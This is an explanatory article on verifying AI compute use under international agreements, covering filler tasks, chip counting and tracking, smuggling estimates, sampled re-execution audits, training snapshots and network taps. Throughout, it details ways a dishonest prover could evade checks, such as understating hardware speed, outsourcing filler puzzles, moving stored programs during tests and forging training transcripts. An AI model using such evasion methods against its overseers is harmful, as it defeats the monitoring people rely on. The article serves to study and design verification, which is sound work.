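# Proving What a Computer Is Running, and That It Is Running Nothing Else

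## The problem: showing that a program runs and that nothing else does

Verifying a computation means establishing what a computer is doing, or has done, without owning the machine or trusting its owner. Cryptographers call the owner the *prover* and the party that checks the *verifier*. The prover makes claims about what its machines run, and the verifier tests those claims without trusting anything the machines report. A company that rents time on a distant server is a verifier if it checks what the server runs. A state that had signed a treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would also be a verifier if it checked whether the other signatories were complying. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* treats the case where prover and verifier are hostile nation states as the most challenging.

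On 2 June 2023, Kenny posted a version of the problem, *How could AIs ‘see’ each other’s source code?*, on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long interest in AI safety. Sending somebody a copy of a program is easy, but Kenny asked what further evidence could persuade the recipient that the copy matches what the sender's machine is running at that moment, let alone what it will run tomorrow. One respondent thought this could be established like any other fact about the world, by attaching a debugger (a tool that reads out a machine's memory while it works), reconstructing the running code and reasoning from there. But the sender may have tampered with the debugger, or may swap the contents of memory after the inspection.

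Another respondent split the question in two. Suppose the verifier can inspect the prover's logs at any time, and the logs must agree with the source code and with everything the prover has visibly done. Sufficiently detailed logs could prove the *positive claim*, that the declared program (the one the prover says it is running) ran as stated. They would not prove the *negative claim*, that nothing else of consequence ran on the same machines, because a second program that writes no logs would leave the first program's logs unchanged. The respondent thought that proving the negative claim inherently requires some knowledge of the prover's computing resources.

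Given that knowledge, the verifier has a crude remedy. Let A be the prover's capacity, the most computation its machines can do in a given time, and let B be the computation the agreed program needs. The verifier demands an additional task, hard to do but easy to check, that uses about A − B. If the machines can do 100 units of work an hour and the agreed program takes 60, the verifier asks for 40 units of something else, which leaves the prover no capacity for secret work. The respondent suggested inverting hash functions, which means finding data that would produce a given short digital fingerprint. He offered the scheme as a "perhaps dystopian" example.

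Two objections came immediately, both about how a prover can misstate its speed. It can make its hardware look slow while the verifier is measuring, by disrupting the machine's caching or discarding some of its results. It can also run faster later than the verifier expects, by using a better algorithm or an unanticipated hardware trick. These tactics can make both numbers in the subtraction wrong, and any error in A or B directly changes the estimate of *hidden capacity*, the computing left over for undeclared work. The respondent conceded the point and suggested that the verifier might insist on standardised hardware. That would help, but someone would have to check that the hardware was standard.

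The other objection was political. No sane ruler in medieval Europe would have agreed to make every able-bodied person enter a triathlon so that a neighbouring kingdom could measure the country's total strength. The reply's author conceded much of this. He had in mind unequal parties, like a feudal lord who gives his vassals busywork so they have no time to plot, and protects them in return. Between equals, he could imagine the measure being used only very briefly, perhaps during important negotiations, and he thought even that unlikely.

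Another reply in the thread considered using timing to check honesty, which needs the same information. A deceptive program that imitates an honest one has slightly more work to do, so a verifier that knew precisely how fast the other machine was and timed its answers might notice the difference.

### Why visible source code presupposes an answer

The question matters especially for agents that would cooperate if they could check each other. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on game theory at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. In this prisoner's dilemma, two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other $3. Each does better by taking the dollar, whatever the other does, so both get $1 when they could have had $3. Suppose instead that each player submits a computer program to make the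 choice, and each program can read the other's source code first. Both players can then submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". Both get $3, and a player who alone switches to a different program gets at most $1. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* because neither player can gain by replacing its program alone.

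An exact match is brittle because one stray space in the code breaks it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies sturdier programs. One of them defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. No opponent can exploit this program, and two copies of it cooperate if the length limit is high enough. The paper's results hold where each side has "full visibility into the other institution's true operating procedures".

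Cooperation depends on each player actually running the program it displays. A player who displays the cooperative program but runs one that always keeps the dollar gets $4 and leaves the honest player with nothing. Proving the positive claim, that the displayed program runs, would stop this fraud, but it would not stop a player from faithfully running the cooperative program alongside a second program that undermines the deal in some other way. The negative claim, that nothing else runs, is true by definition in the formal game, because each player submits exactly one program and that program's output is everything the player does. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests this setting experimentally, with language models writing the programs and the players exchanging code before play. A referee can run both programs in an experiment, but two parties with their own data centres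 have no referee.

However, a verifier may not need certainty. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) tested eight simple programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, giving each a partial signal about its opponent's code instead of the code itself. A program cooperated only if the signal made it sufficiently confident that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. At a required confidence of 0.8, with signals based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a required confidence of 1, only full transparency was enough. Eight toy programs are weak evidence for any particular threshold, but the pattern is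 encouraging for verifiers who will only ever have partial evidence. However, the signal in this model always comes from the program the player submitted, so no player can show one program and run another.

### The same gap in agreements between states

The two claims arise in treaty design even without game theory. *notes on software based compute usage verification* considers the possibility that states agree to pause AI development and then need to check how each other's chips are being used. If the agreement requires every chip to be off or destroyed, inspectors need to establish only the negative claim that nothing is running, and they can do so by visiting the data centres. Verification becomes difficult when an agreement allows the chips to run some programs and forbids others.

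*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes affirmative claims, that chips were doing some specific other thing, from negative claims about what they were not doing. An example of a negative claim is that certain chips could not have taken part in a large training run because the connections between them were too slow. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims as a challenge. The burden is heavier because the evidence has to cover everything the machines could have done in the period, while evidence about one program can support an affirmative claim.

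Some researchers who measure chips from outside assume that the declared program ran and study whether anything else did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the verifier has a trusted electricity meter and asks whether the power drawn leaves room for covert work. The paper assumes that the declared computation ran because a power meter alone cannot confirm it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the verifier does not trust the declaration and must check that the chip runs nothing else, such as hidden training.

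### Chips, memory and the verifier's basic tools

The chips at issue are mostly *AI accelerators*, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally designed for video games. Engineers measure the chips' work in *floating-point operations*, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers stored with the binary equivalent of a movable decimal point. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, can do roughly a thousand trillion of these a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, and about twice as many at 8 bits. So even A has no single value until the parties agree on the kind of arithmetic.

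Computation is only half of what a machine can hide. It also stores data, in several places that differ enormously in size and speed. These are rounded figures for a server with eight H100s:

| Kind of memory | Where it sits | Rough size | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | inside the accelerator | about 100 megabytes per chip | several terabytes a second or more |
| Accelerator memory | beside the chip, in the same package | 80 gigabytes per chip | about 3 terabytes a second |
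| Main memory | elsewhere in the server | 1 to 2 terabytes | hundreds of gigabytes a second, but only about 60 over the link to each accelerator |
| Disk | solid-state drives | tens of terabytes | several gigabytes a second per drive |

An accelerator can read through its own 80 gigabytes of memory in about a fortieth of a second. Fetching the same amount of data takes more than a second from main memory and more than ten seconds from a single drive. A verifier can use these differences in speed, because data that arrive late probably came from somewhere slower than the prover says. Slow storage also matters because a forbidden program that is sitting idle on a disk can start running as soon as the verifier stops looking.

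The verifier can hold the prover to its claims with a few standard tools from cryptography. A *hash function* turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same data always give the same string, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. This makes a hash useful as a *commitment*. The prover hashes its records and sends only the hash. When it later reveals the records, the verifier hashes them again to check whether the prover has altered anything. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes the general form of a commitment, which has two phases. In the first, the sender fixes a value without giving the receiver any information about it. In the second, the sender reveals the value in a way that guarantees it is the original. If the value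 is easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, anyone could discover it by hashing both possibilities, so the sender hashes it together with a random string.

Game theorists use the word "commitment" differently. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a commitment is credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. A cryptographic commitment fixes data but does not oblige anyone to act a certain way later.

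A *random challenge* is a question the prover could not have predicted. Its effectiveness depends on the prover committing to its records before learning which ones the verifier wants to see. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that keeps the verifier's workload low by randomly sampling records to which the prover has already committed.

### Effort, correctness and exhaustion

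A verifier can use these tools to get three kinds of assurance that people often confuse. Suppose a machine can compute ten million hashes a second, and its declared program, a company's payroll run, uses 60% of that capacity for an hour.

To test whether the prover has done some work, the verifier sends a fresh random string and asks for a number that, when hashed together with the string, gives a result beginning with twenty zero bits. The only known method is to try one number after another. Each attempt has a one in 2²⁰ chance of success, so the search takes about a million hashes on average, or a tenth of a second on this machine. The verifier checks the answer with a single hash. Such an answer is called a *proof of work*. It shows that somebody, somewhere, very probably did a lot of hashing after the verifier sent the string, but it doesn't show that the payroll program ran or that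 its output is correct.

The prover can show that a particular result is correct by returning it with a *zero-knowledge proof*. For the total wage bill, this is a mathematical certificate that the total follows from the payroll records, which stay private. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes the prover a lot of computation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) compares this to a puzzle, which is easier to check than to solve. The proof establishes that the wage bill is right, but not whether the prover worked it out during that hour or the week before, or what else the machine was doing meanwhile.

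To verify that the prover has no spare computing capacity, the verifier first subtracts what the payroll program uses from what the machine can do. This leaves four million hashes a second, or 14.4 billion over the hour, enough for roughly 13,700 of the twenty-bit puzzles. The verifier sends the puzzles at a steady rate so that the prover can neither solve them in advance nor save them up for later. However, hash puzzles need almost no memory, so the processor can be fully occupied while many gigabytes of memory hold a dormant program. *notes on software based compute usage verification* deals with storage separately, using memory exhaustion protocols.

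If every answer arrives correct and on time, the processor had no spare capacity, but only if its capacity is ten million hashes a second, the payroll takes six million of them, and this machine solved the puzzles. If the true capacity is twelve million, a sixth of it stays free for the whole hour and the verifier sees nothing wrong. If the prover sends the puzzles to a rented computer in another building, four million hashes a second stay free.

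## Establishing how much computing the other party has

Every negative claim rests on an estimate of capacity, and, as with the payroll machine, the verifier may never notice that its estimate is too low. To see how such an error combines with others, let A and B again be the capacity of the machines and the cost of the declared program, and let W be the cost of the *filler task*, the checkable work that the verifier demands only to occupy what is left. All three are true values, in the same units over the same period. The hidden capacity H is the remainder:

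H = A − B − W

The verifier doesn't know these numbers. It has estimates, A′, B′ and W′, and it sets the size of the filler so that the estimates leave nothing over, which means that A′ − B′ − W′ = 0. Subtracting this from the first equation gives:

H = (A − A′) + (B′ − B) + (W′ − W)

Suppose the verifier believes the machines can do 100 units of work an hour and the program takes 60, so it demands 40 units of filler. In fact the machines can do 105, and the prover has trimmed the program to 54 and found a way to do the filler in 38. Then H = 5 + 6 + 2 = 13. The program's output is correct and every filler answer arrives on time, yet about an eighth of the machines' capacity is free for other work.

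Each of the three errors is small, but they add up because the prover benefits from all of them and can exploit them at once. The verifier could add a safety margin by assuming a capacity of 110, but then an honest prover couldn't finish the filler and would appear to be cheating. If the verifier knows only that the capacity A is between 95 and 105, and an honest prover must always be able to pass, the verifier has to assume 95. A dishonest prover may then have 10 units to spare, even without finding any shortcuts in the program or the filler.

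### Counting chips and timing them

The most direct way to estimate A is to count the chips and multiply by the performance of each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets out a scheme in which states declare which data centres hold AI chips and how many, inspectors check a random sample, and cameras watch the chips and the perimeter between visits. Sampling is good at detecting listed chips that are missing from the building. If 5 per cent of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

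Checking a sample of chips from the list cannot reveal chips that were left off it, so inspectors also have to choose rooms and racks at random and compare everything in them with the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests inspecting data centres for hidden rooms during construction, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Inspectors also need to track chips that break or become obsolete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verified decommissioning, so that nobody can report working chips as dead and secretly resell them.

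Measuring the total computing power of a fleet of different chips requires a common unit, and analysts mostly use the *H100-equivalent*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines it as a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision divided by the H100's. The unit leaves out memory speed, so two fleets with the same total can differ considerably in actual performance.

A site's electricity supply limits A. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts (MW), so a site with a 6 MW connection can't run many more than that at full load. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant sets a similar limit. Both limits are loose because the computing that chips do per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so the same supply can power about two and a half times as much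 computing if the chips are two years newer. The verifier also has to be sure that the site has no second supply. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that coarse energy readings may reveal only large violations.

A speed test gives only a lower bound on the prover's computing power, because the prover can slow its machines down during the test. A machine that completes 100 units of work in an hour may be able to do 105. If the verifier uses the measured speed as A′, any error will be an underestimate, which favours the prover, unless the machine had outside help during the test.

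Standardised hardware narrows the gap between floor and ceiling. The verifier can buy the same model of chip and test it in its own laboratory, where the prover can't slow it down. It can also calculate an upper limit on the chip's speed from its design. An H100 has 528 units for matrix arithmetic, each doing 1,024 operations per clock tick at 16-bit precision. At about 1.83 billion ticks a second, that comes to 989 trillion operations a second. Running the clock faster would raise this limit a little, but better software wouldn't. A better algorithm reduces the number of operations a job needs, so the formula should account for it with a lower B or W.

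Once the verifier knows how fast the prover's chips can run, it can check whether declared work is running slower than it should. Baker and colleagues list declared work that runs "unnecessarily slow" among the signs that a machine is also doing something else. Inspectors still have to establish that the chips are the standard model, for instance by removing a few at random and testing them.

### Sites that nobody declared

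Inspectors can count chips only in buildings they know about, and an undeclared site adds its entire capacity to A − A′. Satellites can find large sites, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check.

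This limit matters more because forbidden work does not need 100,000 chips in one place. Developers are getting better at *distributed training*, in which separate sites train one AI model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a state that splits 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres. The state could easily afford this even if it made the training 30 per cent more expensive, and each site would draw only about as much power as 5,500 American homes. The number of chips needed is also falling, so an amount of hidden computing that is harmless when the parties sign may become dangerous within two years. The report cites an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient every year, which means a job that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024.

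Finding a data centre doesn't show whether it is used for AI, either. The same report counts about 500 worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity, and attributes over 80 per cent of data-centre power use to work other than AI. Inspecting them all would be slow, and some run a government's classified networks. Underwater sites may be less of a worry, since *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes their feasibility at the scale of frontier training as unclear.

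For these reasons the report recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards and searching for secret sites as a supplement. Fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the relevant chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A covert factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and would be larger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplied. Inspectors could follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging to installation. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the location and owner of random samples until the chips are destroyed.

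Chips could also report where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a fresh challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key built into it, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that returns within 10 milliseconds came from at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The prover can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to estimate a chip's position from several such measurements. However, anyone who extracts the key can install it in another device, which then answers from the declared building while the chip works somewhere else.

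The Chip Security Act, an American bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Manufacturers could add the checks by updating the chips' firmware, the software built into them. This might work against smugglers, but a treaty needs checks that also work against states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives firmware tracking only a supplementary role, because owners can refuse the update and current chips' security probably wouldn't withstand a state's attacks.

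### How many chips are unaccounted for

Factory tracking does not cover the millions of chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for these from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public data on AI computing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, but it looked only for large facilities, so a determined search would find more.

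These totals can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping mistake about Oracle's chips that had inflated its world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. That is as large as the error in A in the worked example, though in the opposite direction. Any count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock is growing at the same rate, a three-month-old count leaves out about a fifth of it.

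The best evidence on deliberate evasion comes from American export controls, which have barred the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about 3 per cent of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. A verifier that counted only the chips China had imported legally or made itself would have found about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, when the true total was probably nearer 1.9 million.

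The interval is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though many of the allegations are unproven. Epoch AI scaled this up by assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After allowing for false or failed cases, its median estimate was 530,000. A second calculation, based on the number of dealers in China and the volumes they handle, gave 700,000. The two methods agree fairly well, but the second also has little data behind it. It builds on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, and called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

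Comparing two sets of records can narrow the uncertainty. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison doesn't show whether the other 50,000 or so went to China or elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that trade statistics be used to check whole countries in the same way. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Inspectors under a treaty would have access that export officials never had, so their figures ought to be better, but a government has more ways to hide chips than a smuggler does.

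The verification reports are more confident about future chips than about existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think the tracking of new chips is already technically sufficient, leaving aside legal and commercial obstacles. They expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first task to become intractable as the amount of computing that matters falls. If new chips can't escape tracking, though, the search is needed only once, when the agreement begins. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges physical inspection feasible immediately and secure location reporting at least two years away. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of that report still described chip security as too weak against a well-resourced attacker.

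Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident only about the use of thousands of chips over several months. They note that small violations of different kinds can add up to a large one, such as spare capacity at declared sites combined with a modest hidden site. They suggest halving the permitted threshold for each kind of violation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, which assumes that small data centres matter, rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

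### Work sent to machines outside the count

Even a perfect inventory of the prover's chips would miss computing that the prover rents elsewhere. If it can rent X units of capacity, the capacity available for hidden work is H + X, and X may be much larger than H. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes data centres abroad that Chinese customers use over the internet, a practice that American rules generally permit. An agreement can cover rented machines only if the countries that host them take part or cloud companies identify their customers. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include customer checks by computing providers.

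Outsourcing can also defeat the filler task, as when the payroll machine's owner sends the puzzles to another building. Restricting the machine's outside connections could prevent this, but the right restriction depends on what it is meant to stop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes *interconnect bandwidth limits*, which let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything else. This is meant to let the chips answer users' questions in text while preventing them from joining a distributed training run. Sites training a model with 100 billion parameters might have to exchange 200 gigabytes at every update, which would take more than two days at a megabyte a second, whereas text needs only a few bytes per word. The limit is less effective against training methods that exchange updates less often, but it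 still constrains them.

The payroll machine could send hash puzzles to another computer to solve, even over a very slow connection. It receives about four a second, and each consists of a 32-byte string and a short answer, so the traffic comes to less than 200 bytes a second, a small fraction of what a dial-up modem carried. Deadlines would do little to prevent this, because using a computer 100 kilometres away adds only about a millisecond to a puzzle that takes a tenth of a second to solve. The verifier has to cut the connection completely while the test runs, or choose a filler task that needs too much data to send out in time.

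Complete isolation is possible for a short period. Baker and colleagues describe a guarded room for checking sensitive work, in which the prover blocks wires and radio waves so that its secrets can't leave. The same kind of barrier, under the verifier's control, would stop filler tasks from leaving. But a data centre that serves customers can't stay disconnected for long, and the prover can move stored data while it is connected. An ordinary gigabit link carries 125 megabytes a second, so the prover could move a forbidden 100-gigabyte program out of the building in under 15 minutes before the test, and bring it back just as quickly once the verifier restored the connection.

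## Checking the declared program by records, samples and re-execution

Once the verifier knows what machines the prover has, it can test the positive claim that the declared program ran. Repeating all the work and comparing the results would show whether it did, but would take as many machines as the prover has. The verifier can instead check a sample, as financial auditors do because they can't recheck every transaction.

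Suppose the prover runs a chatbot that answers a million questions a day. An audit of one day's work could go like this:

1. The prover records each answer as it works, along with the question, the exact version of the model, the settings and any random numbers it used. At midnight it commits to all the records by sending the verifier a single hash.
2. The verifier picks 300 of the million records at random.
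3. The prover reveals those 300, and the verifier checks them against the hash.
4. The verifier puts the 300 questions through the declared model again and compares the answers. This is *re-execution*.

A prover can cover a million records with one hash by arranging them in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To show that a particular record was in the tree, the prover sends the record and 20 other hashes (640 bytes), from which the verifier can recompute the top hash. If the prover reveals 300 records this way, the other 999,700 stay private.

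If the prover knew which 300 questions the verifier would choose before it committed to its records, it could run the declared model on those questions, write perfect records for them and invent the rest. It would pass every audit while doing 0.03 per cent of the computation that honest work requires. A predictable choice would be just as bad, because if the verifier always took every thousandth record, a prover that knew this could work out the list itself.

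### How many records to check

If a fraction f of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all genuine with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1 per cent and n at 300, P is about 95 per cent. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, gives values for other sample sizes:

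| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 3/f checks. This number doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. Sampling therefore takes relatively few checks on a large scale, but a small fraction of a large total can still be a lot of computing. In the working paper's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier checks 3,000 requests and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent were false. That would still allow up to 17 million false requests a day, or roughly the work of 200 GPUs.

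The formula assumes that re-execution exposes every false record. If it exposes only half of them, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. The formula also treats all records alike, although one record might cover a second of computing and another a week. A verifier concerned about hidden capacity should therefore choose records in proportion to the computing they cover.

### When the risk of detection is enough

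A 95 per cent chance of detection would be poor protection against somebody who didn't mind getting caught. It may be enough against a *covert adversary*, which cheats only if it expects to get away with it. The term comes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. As the working paper restates their condition, the verifier deters cheating if

P × L > G

where L is what the prover loses if the verifier catches it and G is what it expects to gain. At a P of 0.95, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain. At 0.26 it has to be almost four times as large. Repetition helps, because the prover has to escape every time. A monthly audit with a 26 per cent chance of success has a 97 per cent chance of catching a persistent cheat within a year.

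The condition is much harder to meet where penalties are weak. A cloud company that serves customers a cheaper model than they paid for risks refunds, lawsuits and lost business. A state that cheats risks whatever penalty the other signatories can agree on, and they must first agree that it cheated. The working paper points out that a failed check doesn't reveal its cause, which could be a stray bit flip or a software fault rather than cheating. If the prover expects only one detection in ten to lead to any penalty, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to meet the condition, even at a P of 0.95. Checking more records hardly helps, since P is already close to 1.

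Even the largest realistic penalty may not deter cheating if the gain is a decisive military lead. Deterrence also depends on the prover's own estimate of P, which may be lower than the verifier's. A state can build a replica of the monitoring system, rehearse in secret and cheat only when it finds a method that seems reliable.

### Snapshots of a training run

Training a large AI model is a single computation that can last for months, so it doesn't produce millions of short, similar records as a chatbot does. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how to audit training by sampling chips. During training, the chips hold the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Shavit proposed that each chip's firmware pause the chip at random moments, hash the weights in its memory and store the hash. The moments have to be random because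 the prover could otherwise load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For every hash they found, the prover would have to produce the *training transcript*, which contains the training data in the order they were used, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. The final weights depend on all of this, so Shavit thought it plausible that inventing a different history leading to the same weights would be very hard.

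The sampling formula also gives the number of chips to inspect. Suppose a prover has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a month on a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations, which needs about 3,800 chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those 3,800 will have at least one by the end of the month, so about 3.6 per cent of all the prover's chips will hold evidence of the run. Inspecting 63 random chips a month gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of these. Shavit's figure is similar, at 771 chips a year, or about 64 a month.

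Smaller runs are harder to catch because they leave evidence on fewer chips. Catching a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would require 24,300 inspections a year. The guarantee also covers only runs that use at least twice the permitted computing, because a snapshot from before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

The scheme depends on chips that refuse to run altered firmware. Shavit accepted that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat this protection, and wanted inspectors to check for signs of tampering too. Many of the chips already sold by 2023 lacked the necessary features. The firmware also had no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from ordinary scientific computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit presented the scheme as a set of problems still to be solved.

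### Forged training histories

One of those problems was how to check a transcript without repeating months of training. Shavit started from *proof of learning*, which Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a particular model. The trainer saves a copy of the weights every k steps. The verifier picks some pairs of consecutive copies, loads the first of each pair and trains for k steps on the recorded data. It accepts the pair if the result is within a small distance ε of the second copy.

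Other researchers soon produced false transcripts that passed. Honest re-runs differ slightly, so the verifier has to allow small differences, which also lets a forger pass with copies that are only roughly consistent. The check is also weaker if a forger can predict which pairs will be re-run. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) write in *Verde* that one such scheme re-runs the segments in which the weights changed most, so a forger knows which segments need care. They think such methods may suit only low-value tasks.

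Auditing a treaty is harder than settling who owns a model, because a prover hiding a forbidden run has the real training transcript, which a thief claiming somebody else's model lacks. The prover may also be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training. Shavit suggested making the prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't know which weights a snapshot will record. This is difficult for some forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model's behaviour generates the training data during the run.

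Each run would also have to start from random weights generated by an agreed method, so that the prover couldn't pass off one long run as several short ones. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. These measures would make forgery harder, but Shavit left a provably secure protocol to future work.

### Recording traffic instead of memory

The MIRI working paper proposes collecting evidence from network cables, so that the verifier doesn't have to trust anything inside the prover's chips. Guards and inspectors first make sure that a group of servers, with perhaps a few hundred accelerators, can communicate with the outside only through certain optical fibres. On each fibre, a *network tap* copies the traffic, hashes it in chunks and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic, or a means of reproducing it exactly, and a list of which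 hashes belong to which piece of work. The tap can't read the traffic's contents and nobody can reprogram it, so an attacker has little to exploit.

The verifier starts an audit by sending in a random selection of the hashes. The prover supplies the matching traffic to an isolated set of machines inside its own facility, so its secrets never leave the site. These machines include at least three small clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster reconstructs the requests from the traffic, runs them again and checks whether they complied with the agreement. A result is released only if the clusters agree, and it may contain only the hashes that passed.

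The prover will worry that the verifier's tap is a spying device. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that the tap has sent nothing else. A malicious tap could still signal by varying its timing or the light itself, so the prover's equipment receives the hashes and resends them without those variations. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover hasn't changed them. A small leak remains because a device that deliberately returns a wrong result blocks the output, and each such fault can convey one bit, so the parties have to agree how many faults to tolerate.

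Re-running a large model requires a fast accelerator, which is too complicated for either side to vouch for. The paper proposes controlling the accelerator with a small, simple device that gives it the inputs but withholds the result the prover claimed. Without that result, even a sabotaged accelerator can't easily fake a match.

Several of the parts exist, but nobody has shown the complete system working. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 commercial devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University built a switch that removes hidden signals from network traffic. TrustGuard, a prototype of a small device that checks a larger processor's output before releasing it, needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code. The paper is a working draft and lists cross-checking between mutually distrusted processors among the parts that still need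 engineering validation and adversarial testing. Taps are also less certain for training than for chatbots, because the chips in a training run exchange far more data over their internal links.

### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

All these audits compare a new result with a recorded one, but on AI accelerators the two may differ even if everyone is honest, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip model, the software and how many other requests they are processing.

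*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large language model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with no randomness in its choice of words, and gave 80 different answers. A language model writes in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Each token depends on those before it, so a rounding difference that changes one token may also change the rest of the answer.

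The sampling formula also gives the chance of a false alarm. If 1 per cent of honest records fail to match, an audit of 300 records has a 95 per cent chance of raising at least one. If the verifier excuses occasional mismatches, a cheat can pass off its own as honest ones.

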